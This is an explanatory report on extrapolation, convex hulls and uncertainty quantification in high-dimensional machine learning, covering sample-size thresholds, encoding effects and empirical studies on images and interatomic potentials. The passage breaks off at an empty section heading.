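# Extrapolation and uncertainty quantification in high-dimensional machine learning

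## What do interpolation, extrapolation and uncertainty quantification mean?

In statistics and machine learning, extrapolation means prediction beyond the data that a model learned from, and interpolation means prediction among those data. Uncertainty quantification (UQ) means estimating how wrong a prediction may be, for example with an interval or a probability. The topics are related because a model that is accurate on inputs resembling its training data can be wrong, without warning, on inputs that don't resemble them. Resemblance is easy to judge when an input is a single number, but much harder when it is a 28 by 28 pixel image, which takes 784 numbers to describe.

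Most of the models discussed in this report come from supervised learning. A training set consists of pairs (x, y), where x is an input and y is its observed outcome. A training procedure searches a family of functions for a function f with a small average error on those pairs. People then use f to predict the unknown outcomes of new inputs. The task is called regression if y is a number and classification if y is a category. The input space is the set of all possible inputs, and its dimension is how many numbers describe each input.

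Valdenegro-Toro's (2026) University of Groningen lecture notes, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the problem with a sine wave. The training inputs all lie between −π and π, but the user asks for predictions outside that interval. At x = 3π/2, about 4.7, the sine is −1. A curve that follows the sine up to π and then stays flat gives 0, and one that continues from π in a straight line, with the slope the sine has there, gives about −1.57. All three curves are identical between −π and π, so the training data give no reason to prefer one over the others.

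### Where the training data lie

The training distribution, P, is the probability distribution that generates the training inputs. Its support is the region of input space where those inputs can fall, which in the sine example is the interval from −π to π.

The convex hull of a sample is the smallest convex region that contains all the training inputs. A point x lies in the hull of x₁, …, xₙ if it is a weighted average of them, meaning that x = λ₁x₁ + … + λₙxₙ for some non-negative weights λ₁, …, λₙ that sum to 1. With one input variable, the hull runs from the smallest training value to the largest. With two it is a polygon, and for three *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* (King and Zeng, 2006) compares it to shrink-wrap around the points. The hull depends on which inputs were sampled. If 50 training inputs are drawn uniformly between −π and π, the largest is on average about 0.12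 below π, so the hull is a little smaller than the support.

Distribution shift is a difference between P and the distribution of inputs the model receives in use. An input from a distribution other than P is called out-of-distribution (OOD). *Learning to Extrapolate* (2023) separates a "reweighted" shift, in which the new distribution covers the same support with different frequencies, from an out-of-support shift. If most queries to the sine model fall close to π, the shift is reweighted; if they fall between π and 2π, it is out-of-support. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) also counts changes in how y depends on x as distribution shift. Such a change can ruin predictions even where training data are plentiful, so it is a different failure from extrapolation.

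### Four meanings of extrapolation

Authors use the word "extrapolation" for at least four conditions, and an input can meet one without meeting another. The most established definition is geometric. It says that a prediction is an extrapolation if the input lies outside the convex hull of the training inputs. King and Zeng (2009), in *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, trace this usage back to a treatise on logic from 1874. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) adopts it for machine learning, and the claim that almost every new input in high dimensions is an extrapolation relies on it. Anyone with the training inputs can check whether a point meets this definition by using linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to search for weights λ that make the point a weighted average of the training inputs. If no such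 weights exist, the point is outside the hull.

Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, instead define extrapolation as inference at inputs outside the support of the training distribution, regardless of where the sampled points lie.

An input can lie inside the hull of the training inputs but outside the support of the training distribution, or the reverse. Suppose 100 training inputs are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, and the training distribution puts all its probability on that circle. The centre is the average of the 100 points, so it lies inside the hull and counts as interpolation, yet the distribution never produces a point there and the nearest training input is a full radius away. A new input on the circle, halfway between two neighbouring training inputs, is on the support and only 0.03 from the nearest training input.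 But it falls outside the hull, by about 0.0005, because the edge of the hull runs straight between the two neighbours while the circle bulges outwards. *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?* (2022) accordingly warns against treating every input outside the hull as out-of-distribution.

Defining extrapolation by the support also has a drawback, because nobody observes the support. In a 2009 reply to two critics, Sambanis and Michaelides, who had preferred a support-based definition, King and Zeng imagine data at 0, 1 and 3 and a query at 200. If the analyst assumes a Poisson distribution, whose support is every non-negative whole number, then 200 is on the support and involves no extrapolation. If the analyst assumes a normal distribution, whose support is the entire real line, no query could ever count as extrapolation. King and Zeng seem right that this definition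 is no use as a diagnostic. One repair is to treat an input as off the support when P puts almost no probability near it, but someone then has to choose numbers for "almost" and "near", and the definition becomes more like a measure of distance.

Distance from the training points matters even where the hull and the support agree. If no training input for the sine model happened to fall between 0 and 1, the input 0.5 would be inside the hull and on the support but have no training point close to it. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, use the term "data-centred perspective" for defining extrapolation relative to the available sample. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) points out that a model may predict better just outside the hull, close to known points, than in a sparse area inside it.

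There are several ways to measure "far", and none is canonical:

- King and Zeng take the gap between two points on each variable, as a share of that variable's range, and average over the variables. A value of 0.3 means 30% of the way across the data.
- *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (2022) asks whether a point is more likely to have come from the data distribution or from a uniform spread, on the grounds that the hull may contain many empty areas.
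- *Identifying and characterizing extrapolation in multivariate response data* (2019) draws the boundary from the fitted model itself, using the variance of its predictions at the observed points.

*Everything all at once* (2025), a paper on environmental exposures, acknowledges that regions inside the hull may hold little or no data. It still uses the hull because analysts usually find interpolation easier to accept than extrapolation.

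In the remaining, logical sense, a prediction is an extrapolation if the data and the analyst's assumptions do not determine its value. Without further assumptions, the data do not determine the value of the sine curve at 3π/2, since three curves fit equally well. If we assume that the curve repeats every 2π, the training interval covers exactly one period, and the value at 3π/2 must equal the value at −π/2, a point well inside the data where the curve is −1. The input 3π/2 is still outside the hull, off the support and far from any training point, but the prediction is no longer an extrapolation in the logical sense. Pfister and Bühlmann give linear and periodic models as the standard examples of such assumptions, and they stress that inference off the support is impossible without some assumption of this kind.

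Interpolation needs assumptions too. King and Zeng observe that someone who assumes nothing about the true function can in general learn nothing about inputs outside the data. The assumptions behind interpolation are milder, often just smoothness, and can be tested against nearby data, whereas an assumption about the curve beyond π cannot. If the analyst states no assumption, the model's inductive bias, meaning its tendency to fit some functions rather than others because of its design and training, still determines how the curve continues.

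The phrase "interpolation regime" also causes confusion. In machine learning, it describes a model with zero training error, one whose curve passes through every training point. The term refers only to fit, so a curve through all 50 noisy sine measurements is in the interpolation regime even though it extrapolates at 3π/2. A straight line that misses nearly all of them still interpolates, in the geometric sense, at x = 1, despite being outside that regime. *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* (2021) makes the same distinction: a training set has a convex hull whether or not the model fits it.

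### Uncertainty and its two kinds

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the goal of UQ as systems that "know what they don't know". A chatbot could show a confidence score beside its answers, or a self-driving car could sound an alarm in a scenario it cannot handle, so that the system is useful where it performs well without doing harm elsewhere. A model with UQ returns an interval or a whole probability distribution for y instead of a single number. Ideally, the sine model's interval would be narrow between −π and π and widen outside that range.

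The literature divides uncertainty in two. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the outcome, which more data of the same kind would not remove. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing which function is right, which more data could reduce. Haußmann and colleagues express the split with the law of total variance. Write D for the training data and θ for the unknown function:

Var(y | x, D) = E[Var(y | x, θ)] + Var(E[y | x, θ])

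The outer mean and variance on the right are taken over the functions that are still possible, weighted by their probability given D. The first term is the average noise variance, which is aleatoric. The second is the variance of the mean outcome across the functions, which is epistemic. Suppose each sine measurement has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the three continuations are equally probable. At x = 1 the three coincide, so the epistemic term is zero and the total variance is 0.01. At x = 3π/2 the noise still contributes 0.01, while the spread of the three values, −1, 0 and −1.57, contributes about 0.42.

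The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the model. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that recording an additional feature of each case can reduce the aleatoric part. If the scatter in the sine measurements came partly from changes in room temperature, recording the temperature would let the model explain some of it. *Position* (2025) reports that researchers still disagree about whether aleatoric uncertainty includes error that a better-suited class of models would remove. Haußmann and colleagues accept that much aleatoric uncertainty is relative to the model, using a die roll as their example, but they make an exception for quantum events such as radioactive decay, where the randomness is part of the physics.

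The phrase "which more data could reduce" also needs a qualification that is important for extrapolation. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case with only two possible inputs, 0 and 1. Every training input is 0, and the labels there are fair coin flips. The label at 1 equals a hidden bit, set once by a fair coin flip. No amount of training data gives any information about the bit, so the label at 1 stays as uncertain as it was at the start, but a single observation at 1 would reveal it. This uncertainty is epistemic, since anyone who knew the bit would have none. Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more samples from the same source remove and a part that only a different way of collecting data removes. Similarly, in the sine model, a million more measurements between −π and π would not separate the three continuations,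 but one reasonably precise measurement at 3π/2 would.

### Calibration and coverage

Statements of uncertainty can be wrong, and one way to judge them is by calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is calibrated, an event should happen in about 70% of the cases to which the model assigns a probability of 70%. A calibrated forecast can still be uninformative. Where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

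For intervals, the corresponding idea is coverage, the probability that the interval contains the true outcome. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) distinguish two versions in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*. Let C(X) be the interval that a method gives at input X, and let 1 − α be the target coverage, such as 90%. Marginal coverage requires P{Y ∈ C(X)} ≥ 1 − α, averaged over both inputs and outcomes. Conditional coverage requires P{Y ∈ C(X) | X = x} ≥ 1 − α at every input x. Conformal prediction, a widely used way of building intervals, guarantees marginal coverage if the data are exchangeable, meaning that reordering the old and new data would not change their joint probability.

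The two versions can differ widely. Suppose intervals with 90% marginal coverage contain the truth in 900 of 1,000 cases. Those 900 may all lie among 950 of the cases, a rate of 94.7%, while the intervals for the other 50 all miss the truth. Barber and colleagues give a medical example in which a doctor's 95% intervals achieve their stated coverage on average over all patients but fail for every patient under 25.

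Overall coverage also depends on the mix of cases. If the uncovered group grows from 5% to 20% of the queries and nothing else changes, coverage drops from 90% to about 76%, even though all inputs remain within the support.

Even conditional coverage gives no guarantee outside the support of the training distribution. Its formal definition requires coverage only for "almost all" x, so coverage can fail on any set of inputs that has probability zero under that distribution, including everything outside the support. An interval method could have perfect conditional coverage for the sine model and still give no guarantee at 3π/2.

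## Why do most new inputs fall outside the training data in high dimensions?

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that on any dataset with more than about 100 dimensions, a new input almost never falls inside the convex hull of the training inputs, even if it comes from the same distribution. Keeping new inputs inside the hull would require a training set that grows exponentially with the dimension, and no real training set is that large. They conclude that current models are extrapolating in the geometric sense, and that this need not be a bad sign, since many of those models work well.

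The idea is older than their paper. A well-known textbook by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman makes a similar point in a passage that the reading notes *Linear regression and KNN* (2018) reproduce. The passage imagines N points spread uniformly through a ball of radius 1 in p dimensions, and asks how far the centre is from the nearest of them. One point lies within distance r of the centre with probability r^p, so all N points miss that region with probability (1 − r^p)^N. Setting this to one half gives the median distance to the nearest point:

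r = (1 − 2^(−1/N))^(1/p)

With 500 points in ten dimensions, r is about 0.52, so even the point nearest the centre is usually closer to the surface than to the centre. In *Introduction to Local Methods for Regression and Classification*, university course notes on the same book, the median distance rises from 0.067 for 10 points in one dimension to 0.091 for 10,000 points in four, even though the sample grows tenfold with each added dimension. According to the textbook, most points are near an edge of the sample, where a model must extrapolate from neighbouring points instead of interpolating between them.

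According to the appendix of *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, generalising in high dimensions requires extrapolating beyond the hull of the training data even without distribution shift, because the volume of a high-dimensional object concentrates near its boundary. In a 100-dimensional ball, for example, the outermost 5% of the radius holds 99.4% of the volume. The appendix also gives the example of a circle like the one described earlier, where new points fall outside the hull no matter how densely the sample covers the circle.

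These arguments are suggestive, but a point near the edge of a ball can still be inside the hull if enough samples surround it, so we need to know how many samples are enough.

### Separating a point from the sample

A point x is outside the convex hull of the samples exactly when a hyperplane (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) separates it from all of them. If x lies further than every sample in some direction, it can't be a weighted average of the samples, because a weighted average can't exceed the largest number that goes into it. Conversely, by a standard theorem of convex geometry, every point outside the hull lies further than all the samples in some direction.

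In one dimension, a new point x is outside the hull only if it is a new maximum or minimum, which happens with probability 2/(N + 1), or about 0.2% after 1,000 samples. In higher dimensions, x is outside the hull if it lies farther out than every training point in at least one of infinitely many directions. The obvious direction to check is the one from the centre of the data towards x.

In standard Gaussian data, each of the d coordinates is an independent normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1. The squared length of a new point x is a sum of d terms that average 1, so x typically lies about √d from the centre. But a training sample's position along the direction of x is a single normal variable with variance 1, whatever d is. As d grows, x therefore lies further out in its own direction, while the spread of the samples in that direction stays the same. The probability that a given sample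 lies beyond a typical x in that direction is about 16% for d = 1, 0.08% for d = 10, 4 in a million for d = 20 and 8 × 10^(−24) for d = 100. With 10,000 samples in 20 dimensions, there is about a 96% chance that none of them lies beyond a typical new point in that point's direction.

Statisticians call the relevant quantity half-space depth, or Tukey depth. The depth of x is the smallest probability that the distribution gives to any half-space containing x, where a half-space is everything on one side of a flat cut. For Gaussian data, the smallest half-space is the one just described. Hayakawa, Lyons and Oberhauser (2021) proved that depth determines the required sample size to within a factor that grows only linearly with dimension. If α is the depth of x, and N is the smallest sample size that gives x at least an even chance of being inside the hull, then

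1/2 ≤ αN ≤ 3d + 1

This holds for any distribution. The centre of a Gaussian has depth 1/2, so in 100 dimensions at most 602 samples are enough to give it an even chance of lying inside their convex hull. The hull therefore includes the middle of the data after relatively few samples, but most new inputs fall outside it because hardly any of them are near the middle.

### How many points the hull needs

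Brazitikos, Giannopoulos and Pafis (2022), in *Threshold for the expected measure of random polytopes*, turn this into a general threshold. They consider log-concave distributions, meaning those whose density has a concave logarithm. The class includes Gaussians and uniform distributions on convex shapes. For a random input X with mean zero, define

Λ(ξ) = ln E[e^(ξ·X)]

Λ*(x) = the maximum over ξ of (x·ξ − Λ(ξ))

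Λ*, the Cramér transform, measures how extreme x is under the distribution. The depth of x is at most e^(−Λ*(x)) by a standard tail bound. A point x is inside the hull only if every half-space containing x also contains at least one sample, so the hull of N samples contains x with probability at most N·e^(−Λ*(x)). This probability is close to zero when ln N is well below Λ*(x).

Averaging over x gives the threshold. The hull contains almost no new points if ln N is well below the mean of Λ*, and almost all of them if ln N is well above it. The main condition is that Λ* varies little compared with its mean. Brazitikos and colleagues prove the almost-none case for log-concave distributions in general and the almost-all case for uniform distributions on convex bodies. They treat the Gaussian by direct calculation.

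For standard Gaussian data, Λ(ξ) = |ξ|²/2 and Λ*(x) = |x|²/2. The mean of |x|² is d, so the mean of Λ* is d/2, and N must be about e^(d/2). This is about 22,000 points for d = 20, 3.3 million for d = 30 and 5 × 10^21 for d = 100. Conversely, N points cover about 2 ln N dimensions. Fifty thousand points cover about 22 dimensions, a million cover 28 and a trillion cover 55. Making a dataset a million times larger therefore adds fewer than 30 dimensions.

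The rule e^(d/2) gives only the leading term, and at moderate d it underestimates the number of points needed. In 20 dimensions, a Gaussian point at the typical distance √20 has a depth of about 3.9 in a million. The inequality of Hayakawa and colleagues then implies that an even chance of capturing it takes between 130,000 and 16 million points.

The threshold is different for other shapes. *Random Volumes in d-dimensional Polytopes* (Frieze, Pegden and Tkocz, 2020) reviews the results for uniform data in a cube and in a ball, and adds one for the simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle. The ball has the highest threshold, a result the paper credits to Pivovarov (2007).

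| Distribution of the points | Points needed (leading term) | d = 20 | d = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard Gaussian | e^(d/2) | 22,000 | 5 × 10^21 |
| Uniform in a simplex | at least e^(0.577d) | 100,000 | 10^25 |
| Uniform in a cube | 2.14^d | 4 million | 10^33 |
| Uniform in a ball | d^(d/2) | 10^13 | 10^100 |

Groemer proved that, among convex bodies of equal volume, uniform samples from a ball have the smallest expected convex hull. In *A note on volume thresholds for random polytopes*, Chakraborti, Tkocz and Vritsiou (2020) use this classical theorem to show that no convex body needs more uniform samples than a ball for their hull to cover a given fraction of its volume on average. They also prove that for symmetric log-concave data on a convex body, the number of points needed to cover a substantial fraction of the volume grows at least exponentially with dimension.

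All these numbers are for training inputs and new inputs that have the same distribution. If the training inputs are spread much more widely, the number needed may no longer grow exponentially with dimension. *Threshold phenomena for high-dimensional random polytopes* (Bonnet, Chasapis and colleagues, 2018) studies samples from a family of bell-shaped distributions with adjustable width. When the standard deviation of the samples in each direction is far more than √d times that of the new points, 3d ln d samples are enough to capture nearly all new points as d grows. For d = 100, that is about 1,400 samples. Someone who can choose where to collect training data, as in a designed experiment, may therefore be able to keep later queries inside the hull, which is impractical when the extra data only comes from the same distribution as the queries.

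### A misquoted theorem

Balestriero and colleagues open with a theorem about points uniformly distributed in a ball. As printed, it states that the probability of a new point landing inside the convex hull of N sampled points tends to 1 if N is greater than 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if N is smaller. They credit it to Bárány and Füredi (1988), in *On the shape of the convex hull of random points*. But the 1988 threshold, near 2^(d/2), is instead the sample size up to which all the sampled points are corners of their hull, with none inside the hull of the rest.

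A rough calculation shows why the two questions have such different answers. Ignoring smaller factors, a point at radius r in the unit ball has a depth of about (1 − r²)^(d/2), so the convex hull of N samples contains it once N(1 − r²)^(d/2) reaches about 1. The samples are no longer all corners once just one of them lies inside the hull of the others. This is easiest for the innermost sample, whose radius satisfies r^d ≈ 1/N. Both conditions hold at r² = 1/2, which gives N ≈ 2^(d/2).

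A typical new point is much further out. Half the ball's volume lies beyond the radius r where r^d = 1/2, and at that radius 1 − r² is only about 1.4/d. The depth there is about (1.4/d)^(d/2), so the hull needs roughly (d/1.4)^(d/2) samples to contain half of all new points. Chakraborti and colleagues report a matching refinement, in which the hull covers a fraction e^(−c) of the ball when N grows like (d/2c)^(d/2).

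At d = 100, the corner threshold 2^(d/2) is about 10^15, while Pivovarov's d^(d/2) is 10^100. The refined formula puts the halfway point near 10^93. With 10^20 training points in 100 dimensions, the hull would cover less than a billionth of the ball, although the theorem as printed implies that it would contain nearly every new point.

So the "probability 1" half of the printed theorem is false. The "probability 0" half is true but much weaker than it could be, since new points stay outside even for sample sizes far larger than 2^(d/2)/d. The mistake makes interpolation look easier than it is, so correcting it strengthens the paper's conclusion.

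### Which dimension counts

Real data rarely fill their input space. Photographs are a tiny part of all possible pixel arrays, and researchers often describe them as lying near a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. The number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the manifold is its intrinsic dimension. A low intrinsic dimension does not necessarily bring new inputs inside the hull of the training data.

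Balestriero and colleagues tested this on three kinds of synthetic data, using 500,000 random trials to estimate the probabilities:

- For Gaussian data filling all d dimensions, the sample size needed to keep a constant chance of interpolation grew exponentially with d.
- For data on a continuous nonlinear curve, which has intrinsic dimension 1 but winds through all d dimensions, it also grew exponentially.
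- For Gaussian data confined to a flat four-dimensional subspace, it did not grow at all as they enlarged the space around it.

They conclude that the effect depends on d*, the dimension of the smallest flat subspace containing all the data. If the readings from a thousand sensors are all linear combinations of four underlying quantities, d* is 4, and a few thousand records would cover most new readings. The claim in their abstract about "any high-dimensional (>100) dataset" is therefore too broad unless "dimension" means d*. The appendix to *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* mistakenly attributes the effect to high intrinsic dimension, even though the circle in its own illustration has intrinsic dimension 1.

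Even d* doesn't determine how many samples are needed when the data are curved or irregular. On a circle, d* is only 2, yet the hull of a finite sample never contains a new point. On a path that follows the straight edges of a simplex from corner to corner, a new point is inside the hull as soon as there is a sample on each side of it on the same edge. Twenty samples per edge capture about 90% of new points, so the total needed for that coverage grows only in proportion to the number of edges. The exponential growth reported in the paper is therefore specific to its curve and doesn't hold for every dataset with the same d*.

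Inputs made of d yes/no answers are corners of a d-dimensional cube. Bonnet and colleagues cite a result of Dyer, Füredi and McDiarmid that the convex hull of about 1.21^d randomly chosen corners fills nearly the whole cube. For d = 100, that is roughly 240 million corners out of 10^30. Yet any corner not in the sample is outside the hull, because no corner is an average of other corners.

Balestriero and colleagues showed that pictures of data can mislead. They drew all the corners of a cube in eight or more dimensions in two dimensions, using eight popular methods, including t-SNE, which tries to keep neighbouring points together. Many corners appeared in the middle of the others, although none of them is inside the hull of the rest.

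### Images and learned features

The same paper then tests three image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR (small colour photographs) and ImageNet (larger photographs, each with 150,528 values). It reduces each image to a limited number of values, either by keeping only a central patch or by smoothing and shrinking the picture, and counts how many test images fall inside the hull of the training images. With both methods, the share inside the hull falls roughly exponentially as the number of values rises, and becomes negligible well before the images reach full size.

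If a full image is a weighted average of training images, then its central patch is the same weighted average of their central patches. An image whose patch is outside the hull of the training patches must therefore be outside the hull of the full training images. The largest patches had 147 values, less than 1% of an ImageNet image, but that was enough to exclude nearly all test images. As patches grew, the share of test patches inside the hull fell fastest for MNIST, then CIFAR, then ImageNet. The paper attributes this to differences in d*. For patches of the same size, ImageNet needed the fewest directions to account for 90% to 99% of the variance, and MNIST needed the most.

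A neural network first converts an image's raw pixels into a list of learned features, called an embedding, and new images might fall inside the hull of the training embeddings. A test of this idea used 512 features per image, computed in three ways: by multiplying the pixels by random weights, with an untrained ResNet18 network, and with the same network after training on ImageNet. Then 10, 20 or 30 of the 512 features were picked at random. The percentages of test images inside the hull were as follows.

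| Dataset and training images | Features | 10 dimensions | 20 dimensions | 30 dimensions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, 50,000 | Random projection | 83 | 12 | 0 |
| | Untrained ResNet18 | 94 | 21 | 0 |
| | Trained ResNet18 | 95 | 52 | 14 |
| CIFAR, 50,000 | Random projection | 89 | 41 | 15 |
| | Untrained ResNet18 | 88 | 23 | 0 |
| | Trained ResNet18 | 92 | 21 | 0 |
| ImageNet, 1 million | Random projection | 81 | 48 | 22 |
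| | Untrained ResNet18 | 91 | 30 | 3 |
| | Trained ResNet18 | 90 | 26 | 1 |

The Gaussian rule predicts the broad pattern correctly. In 10 dimensions it requires only about 150 points, and at least 81% of test images fall inside in every combination. In 30 dimensions it requires 3.3 million points, more than any of the three training sets contains, and the share of test images inside is close to zero in most combinations.

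At 20 dimensions the rule does worse. Both 50,000 and 1 million exceed 22,000, so most test images should be inside, but most are inside in only one of nine cases. The refined range of 130,000 to 16 million fits better, since 50,000 images fall below it and 1 million fall within it.

The features are also not exactly Gaussian. If they were, the half-space depth bound implies that fewer than 10% of test points would fall inside the hull of 50,000 points in 30 dimensions, but 15% do for random projections of CIFAR. One plausible reason is that photographs differ in overall contrast, so low-contrast ones land near the centre, where the hull easily covers them. The 14% for trained features on MNIST is less informative because it varied by 12 percentage points either way.

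The percentages also make images seem more likely to fall inside the hull of the embeddings than they are, because a classifier uses all 512 features at once and each added feature can only remove images from the hull. Projections that preserve the distances between points are unlikely to help either. The standard guarantee for these projections, the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, requires at least 24 ln N/(3ε² − 2ε³) dimensions to keep every distance within a factor of 1 ± ε. With N = e^(d/2) points, enough to cover d Gaussian dimensions, this comes to at least 12d dimensions, more than the original data had.

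## Does falling outside the convex hull make a prediction worse?

Nearly every new photograph lies outside the convex hull of the training photographs, yet good classifiers label most of them correctly, so being outside the hull doesn't by itself prevent accurate prediction. It could still make predictions worse on average, and researchers have taken three main positions on whether it does.

Balestriero and colleagues argue that the hull is a poor guide to error, since some models outperform people despite extrapolating almost all the time. But they don't measure whether the same models are more accurate inside the hull. Nobody could measure this with full-size images, because hardly any test images fall inside the hull.

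Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, measured how far each test image was from the training set's convex hull by finding the nearest point in the hull, a blend of training images. All the test images in MNIST and CIFAR-10 were outside the hull. The farthest CIFAR-10 image was about 3,500 from it, measured as the straight-line distance between lists of pixel values. By comparison, the hull's diameter was 13,621, and two training images were on average 4,838 apart. Yousefzadeh calls this moderate extrapolation. The distance is too large to dismiss as noise, since moving an image to the hull visibly changes the object in it, but the image still belongs with the training data.

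On this view, accuracy depends on decision boundaries, the surfaces where a classifier switches from one class to another. Training shapes these boundaries inside the hull, and accuracy on new images depends on how they continue a short way beyond it. In a two-dimensional experiment, Yousefzadeh trained the same 30-neuron network in three ways. All three versions separated the training classes perfectly, but their boundaries could differ outside the hull. Yousefzadeh distinguishes going a short way outside the hull from leaving the scope of the training data, as when a model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs confidently labels a handwritten digit as a cat.

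As a reference for what counts as "moderate", the paper's appendix uses random test points, which it places orders of magnitude further from the hull of random training points. That looks overstated. A point chosen uniformly from all possible CIFAR-sized pixel arrays is about 4,080 from the centre of the pixel range, and the average of 50,000 such points, which lies inside their hull, is very close to that centre. Random test points are therefore at most about 4,100 from the hull, only a sixth further than the farthest real image.

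*Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot, 2022) argues that networks do interpolate, but in an internal space with far fewer dimensions than the image. Bonnasse-Gahot sides with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has long argued that neural networks extrapolate badly, and the AI researcher François Chollet, who describes their ability as "local generalization", meaning that they perform well near the training points and worse further away.

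Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, thinks both accounts are probably right, because most predictions fall outside the data's convex hull but are close to interpolation on the data's manifold. Both can be true because hull membership depends on how the inputs are encoded.

### The hull depends on the encoding

Bonnasse-Gahot's simplest example has one input variable and two neurons. Each neuron's response follows a bell curve that peaks at a preferred input value. The training set is two points on a line, and all the test points lie between them, inside the hull. If we describe each point by the two neurons' responses, the line becomes a curve in a plane. The hull is now the straight segment joining the two training points, and every test point is off it.

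For example, suppose the two responses to an input s are e^(−(s+1)²/2) and e^(−(s−1)²/2), and the training points are at −1 and 1. Their codes are (1, 0.135) and (0.135, 1). The responses in each code add up to 1.135, so they also add up to 1.135 in any weighted average of the two codes. The input 0 has the code (0.607, 0.607), which adds up to 1.213, so its code is outside the hull even though the input is halfway between the training points.

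The same thing happens without any neural network. Suppose a model has two inputs and its only training points are (1, 100) and (100, 1). The query (10, 10) is outside their hull, because the coordinates of any weighted average of the two add up to 101. After taking base-10 logarithms, the training points are (0, 2) and (2, 0), and the query is (1, 1), their midpoint. Taking logarithms neither adds nor removes information, so the hull alone can't mark the limit of what we can learn from the data. Reversible linear changes, such as a change of units or a rotation, preserve weighted averages and therefore hull membership, but nonlinear changes often don't.

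An experiment by Marcus, recounted by Freeborn, has the same ambiguity. Marcus trained a network to return whatever number it received, using only even numbers. It did well on nearby even numbers and gave nonsense for odd ones, which Marcus treats as a failure to extrapolate. On the number line, 7 lies between 6 and 8, so it is inside the hull of the even numbers. But if the network receives its numbers as binary digits, every even number ends in 0, and so does every average of them. All odd numbers are then outside the hull, which would have correctly predicted the failure.

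An encoding can also put inputs inside the convex hull by discarding information the prediction needs. If it maps every input to the same number, every possible input falls inside the hull, but that gives no reason to trust the predictions. Anyone who claims that a network interpolates in an internal space therefore has to show that the space keeps the information relevant to the prediction.

### Interpolation inside a network

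Bonnasse-Gahot tried to show this for classifiers trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, each with a last hidden layer of 128 units. A second network, called an autoencoder, compressed the activities of those units into a narrow layer of 2, 4, 8 or 16 units, then estimated the original activities from that layer. Bonnasse-Gahot fed these estimates into the rest of the original classifier, without retraining it, and measured its accuracy. If accuracy stayed close to the original, the narrow layer had kept the information needed for classification.

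Four to eight dimensions were enough, and better classifiers needed fewer. In these low-dimensional spaces, the vast majority of test points were inside the convex hull of the training points. The method also recovered the correct number of dimensions on artificial data where that number was known.

Yousefzadeh also looked for interpolation inside a network, but every test image was still outside the hull in a 64-dimensional layer of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. Yousefzadeh took this as evidence against a low-dimensional manifold on which networks interpolate. That conclusion doesn't follow because, as the two-neuron example shows, points on a curved surface can be outside the hull in the layer's coordinates while lying between training points along the surface.

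But the autoencoder result is weaker than it looks. In eight dimensions, the Gaussian rule requires only about 55 training points, so most test points are almost guaranteed to fall inside the hull, and the argument depends entirely on whether this is the right space in which to test for extrapolation. The autoencoder learned only from training images and compresses each image into eight numbers, so it may discard whatever is new about a test image. The accuracy check shows that the discarded information didn't matter for choosing among ten labels on ordinary test images, but it might matter for a different task or a more unusual image.

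The 16-dimensional version provides more useful evidence because about half the test points were inside the hull, so Bonnasse-Gahot could compare them with the points outside. Accuracy fell as distance to the nearest training point grew. Both inside and outside the hull, correctly classified points were closer to the training set than misclassified ones. A logistic regression that predicted correctness from distance, hull membership and their interaction gave most of the weight to distance. Being inside the hull also helped for the simplest networks on MNIST, but this effect was not reliable across the other networks, datasets and distance measures. The effect of distance was much more consistent, with some exceptions for the simplest networks on CIFAR-10, which classified poorly anyway.

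A trained classifier tends to cluster images by class in this space. A test image far from all the training points may lie between clusters, so its distance partly reflects the network's uncertainty about its class. One of the distance measures uses the nearest training point of the correct class, which is unknown at prediction time.

### Predicting forces between atoms

Researchers can also test this question in chemistry, where the data are very different. A machine-learning potential predicts the energy of a group of atoms, and the forces on them, much faster than the quantum-mechanical calculations it learns from. Its inputs are long lists of features that describe each atom's surroundings. Many researchers had assumed that these models are accurate because new arrangements of atoms fall between those in the training data.

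Zeni, Anelli and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the robust extrapolation of high-dimensional machine learning potentials*, checked how often test points fall inside the convex hull of the training data. They used three collections: liquid water for training with 54 phases of ice for testing, six pure elements, and a 13-atom gold cluster simulated at five temperatures. They summarised the features by their principal components, the directions in which the data vary most. Every test point was inside the hull with two components, but almost none were with 10 to 20. Some test environments for copper, nickel, silicon and germanium stayed inside only because they were virtually identical to training ones. After the researchers removed those duplicates, the share inside fell to zero for all six elements at around 15 components.

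They also asked whether an accurate model might rely on only a few components, in which the test points lie inside the hull. The models for the elements and the gold cluster did not, since they reached their best accuracy only with enough components to put most test points outside. These models were linear in the features, which may help explain their success. If energy is close to a linear function of the features, the same weights apply inside and outside the hull, so being outside does not in itself make a prediction worse.

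Training density was a better guide to error. Zeni and colleagues estimated the density at each test point from the volume needed to enclose a number of the nearest training points, which they computed using the data's intrinsic dimension. Average force errors rose as density fell. But in their supplement, the distance to the nearest training point and the disagreement among five models trained on different subsets of the data did about as well. With all three measures, errors at a given value still varied by about half their average. A density estimate that ignored the intrinsic dimension did worse.

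### Comparing errors inside and outside

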